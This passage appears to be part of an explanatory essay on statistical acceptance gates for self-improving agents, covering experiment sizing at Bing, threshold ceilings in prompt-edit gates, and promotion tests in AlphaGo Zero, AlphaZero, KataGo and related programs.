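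In Azevedo and colleagues' model, small tests of many ideas are better when the third moment of the true effects, the average of their cubes, is infinite. This is roughly the case when effects twice as large are no more than eight times as rare. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) summarizes a more specific result from *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, the version published in 2020. For one family of distributions with heavy enough tails, the best plan is to divide the users equally among all the ideas.

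Azevedo and colleagues then studied about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine, where a typical test had about 20 million users. Their estimates imply that effects of twice a given size were only two to four times as rare as effects of that size, well inside the range that favors small tests. They concluded that Bing's tests were larger than necessary. Bing also screened ideas before testing them, and dropping that screening would have allowed 20% more experiments.

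The model assumes that gains add up, that the company starts with a fixed set of ideas and that a test uses no resources except users. A self-improving agent may not meet these conditions. Its accuracy can't rise above 100%, and it has to write each candidate, which may take more computing time than testing it. The result is a good reason to estimate the spread of true effects before choosing a test size, but Bing's figures can't be assumed to hold for prompt edits.

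Testing in stages reduces the number of task attempts a strict gate requires. The Darwin Gödel Machine first tested each new agent on 10 tasks, and only those that could still edit code went on to 50 more. On SWE-bench, agents that scored above 40% and ranked in the archive's top two were tested on another 140. About half of the 80 agents passed the first stage, so the first two stages took roughly 2,900 task attempts, compared with 16,000 if every agent had been tested on all 200 tasks.

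### Too little left to gain

A fixed threshold also becomes harder to reach as the system improves. PACE, ZayxShawn's gate for prompt edits, accepts a candidate only if it has at least eight wins on 40 questions, and a candidate can win only on questions that the incumbent gets wrong. Once the incumbent gets 33 right, only seven wins are possible, so the gate rejects every candidate, even one that answers all 40 correctly.

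Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a similar ceiling for agents that rewrite the prompts, code and tools around a fixed language model. Their first rule requires a minimum gain from tasks that the incumbent failed. It also sets a limit, δ, on the average change in either direction on tasks that the incumbent had solved. The required gain has to be large enough to cover the worst case, in which all of that allowed change is a loss. If the measurement errors stay within their assumed limits, no candidate can pass once

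incumbent's score ≥ 1 − (1 − Z) × δ − ε

where Z is the incumbent's failure rate and ε is the allowance for measurement error.

Suppose every task counts as either solved or failed, δ is 5% and ε is 3 points. The ceiling is then about 92.4%. An agent at that level fails 7.6% of tasks, so no change can add more than 7.6 points. The rule subtracts 4.6 points for possible losses (5% of the 92.4% already solved) and 3 points for measurement error, which together cancel the largest possible gain. If δ were 10%, the ceiling would be 88.2%. Even with perfect measurement (ε = 0), the ceiling would be 95.2% at a δ of 5%.

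The rule causes the ceiling, so the agent may still be able to improve. Cai and colleagues' second rule subtracts the losses measured for each candidate instead of assuming the largest allowed loss. An agent at 94% might receive an edit that fixes half its failures and breaks nothing, a gain of 3 points. The first rule can't accept this edit, but the second can if its allowance for error is small enough.

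As the incumbent improves, the remaining gains get smaller and take more test questions to detect. Suppose each good edit fixes a fifth of the incumbent's remaining failures and breaks nothing. To produce eight wins, the test needs about 40 questions that the incumbent gets wrong. That takes 80 questions in total when the incumbent is right half the time, 800 when it is right 95% of the time, and 4,000 when it is right 99% of the time.

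Cai and colleagues prove a related lower bound for any validation method that rarely accepts a candidate that is not an improvement. If the share of outputs flagged as failures stays fixed, halving the gap to a perfect score at least doubles the minimum number of runs needed in the worst case. The bound is a better guide to this growth than to actual test sizes, since it requires only two runs when 20% of outputs are flagged and the gap is 1 point.

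A search can also stall for lack of evidence long before it reaches a ceiling. Cai and colleagues generated 288 modifications to an agent that solves data-science programming problems. In a later check with repeated runs, about 95 appeared to meet the target for gains and stability, but the original gate, which used 48 tasks per comparison, had accepted only two. It rejected one edit with an estimated gain of 14.6 points from previously failed tasks because the cautious lower limit was 3.8 points and the gate required 5. The later runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the checking tasks.

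Some of the other 95 probably looked good by chance, since the estimates were noisy and Cai and colleagues confirmed only that one rejected edit with high confidence. But the case shows why operators should check rejected candidates before blaming the proposer for a stall. Hamm and Zhang's gate with a guaranteed margin of 19 points stalled in the same way.

Operators can use more test questions, add harder ones, or set the margin as a share of the remaining failures. They can also stop the search if the remaining gain isn't worth running thousands of questions.

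### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's Go programs are a well-known case of researchers removing a gate. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, and the best network so far generated the training games. A new network replaced the best one only if it won 55% of the games in a match between them (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Each match had 400 games, so an equally good network had about a 2% chance of passing, and one that would win 52% of games in the long run had about an 11% chance.

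AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, dropped this test. It kept a single network, updated it continually and always used the latest version to generate games. AlphaZero won a 100-game match 60–40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. If the two programs were equally strong, AlphaZero would win at least 60 of the 100 games about 3% of the time.

The match shows that a program can reach a superhuman level at Go without the gate. It can't show that removing the gate made the program stronger, because DeepMind changed other things too. AlphaZero trained on different hardware, kept the same search settings for every game, and no longer used the symmetry of the Go board to create extra training examples. It also didn't play the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for much longer.

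AlphaGo Zero's gate was also less restrictive than it sounds, because it only decided which network generated games. Training continued from the latest network even after that network failed the test, so small gains could accumulate until a later network passed. A rejected prompt edit is usually discarded, so a strict gate on edits can lose improvements that AlphaGo Zero's gate only delayed. A bad network that passed did limited harm, since later games would replace the poor training games it produced.

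In *Hyper-Parameter Sweep on AlphaZero General*, Wang, Emmerich and colleagues (2019) came closer to isolating the threshold's effect. They trained a small program to play Othello on a 6×6 board and varied only the share of 40 games that a new network had to win to be accepted. A threshold of 60% gave the best playing strength, while 70% made progress too slow. If there are no draws, a network that wins 60% of its games on average has only about a 13% chance of winning at least 70% over 40 games. The experiment had one run per threshold and none without a gate, so it is weak evidence for any particular value.

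Later Go programs made different choices. KataGo, described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), kept a light gate that requires a new network to win at least 100 of 200 games. A network equal to the current one passes slightly more than half the time. *SAI* (2019) describes a program for the smaller 9×9 board that promoted every new network without a test in its first run. In the second run, its developers saved ten networks per generation, played each against the previous generation's network and promoted the one that did best.
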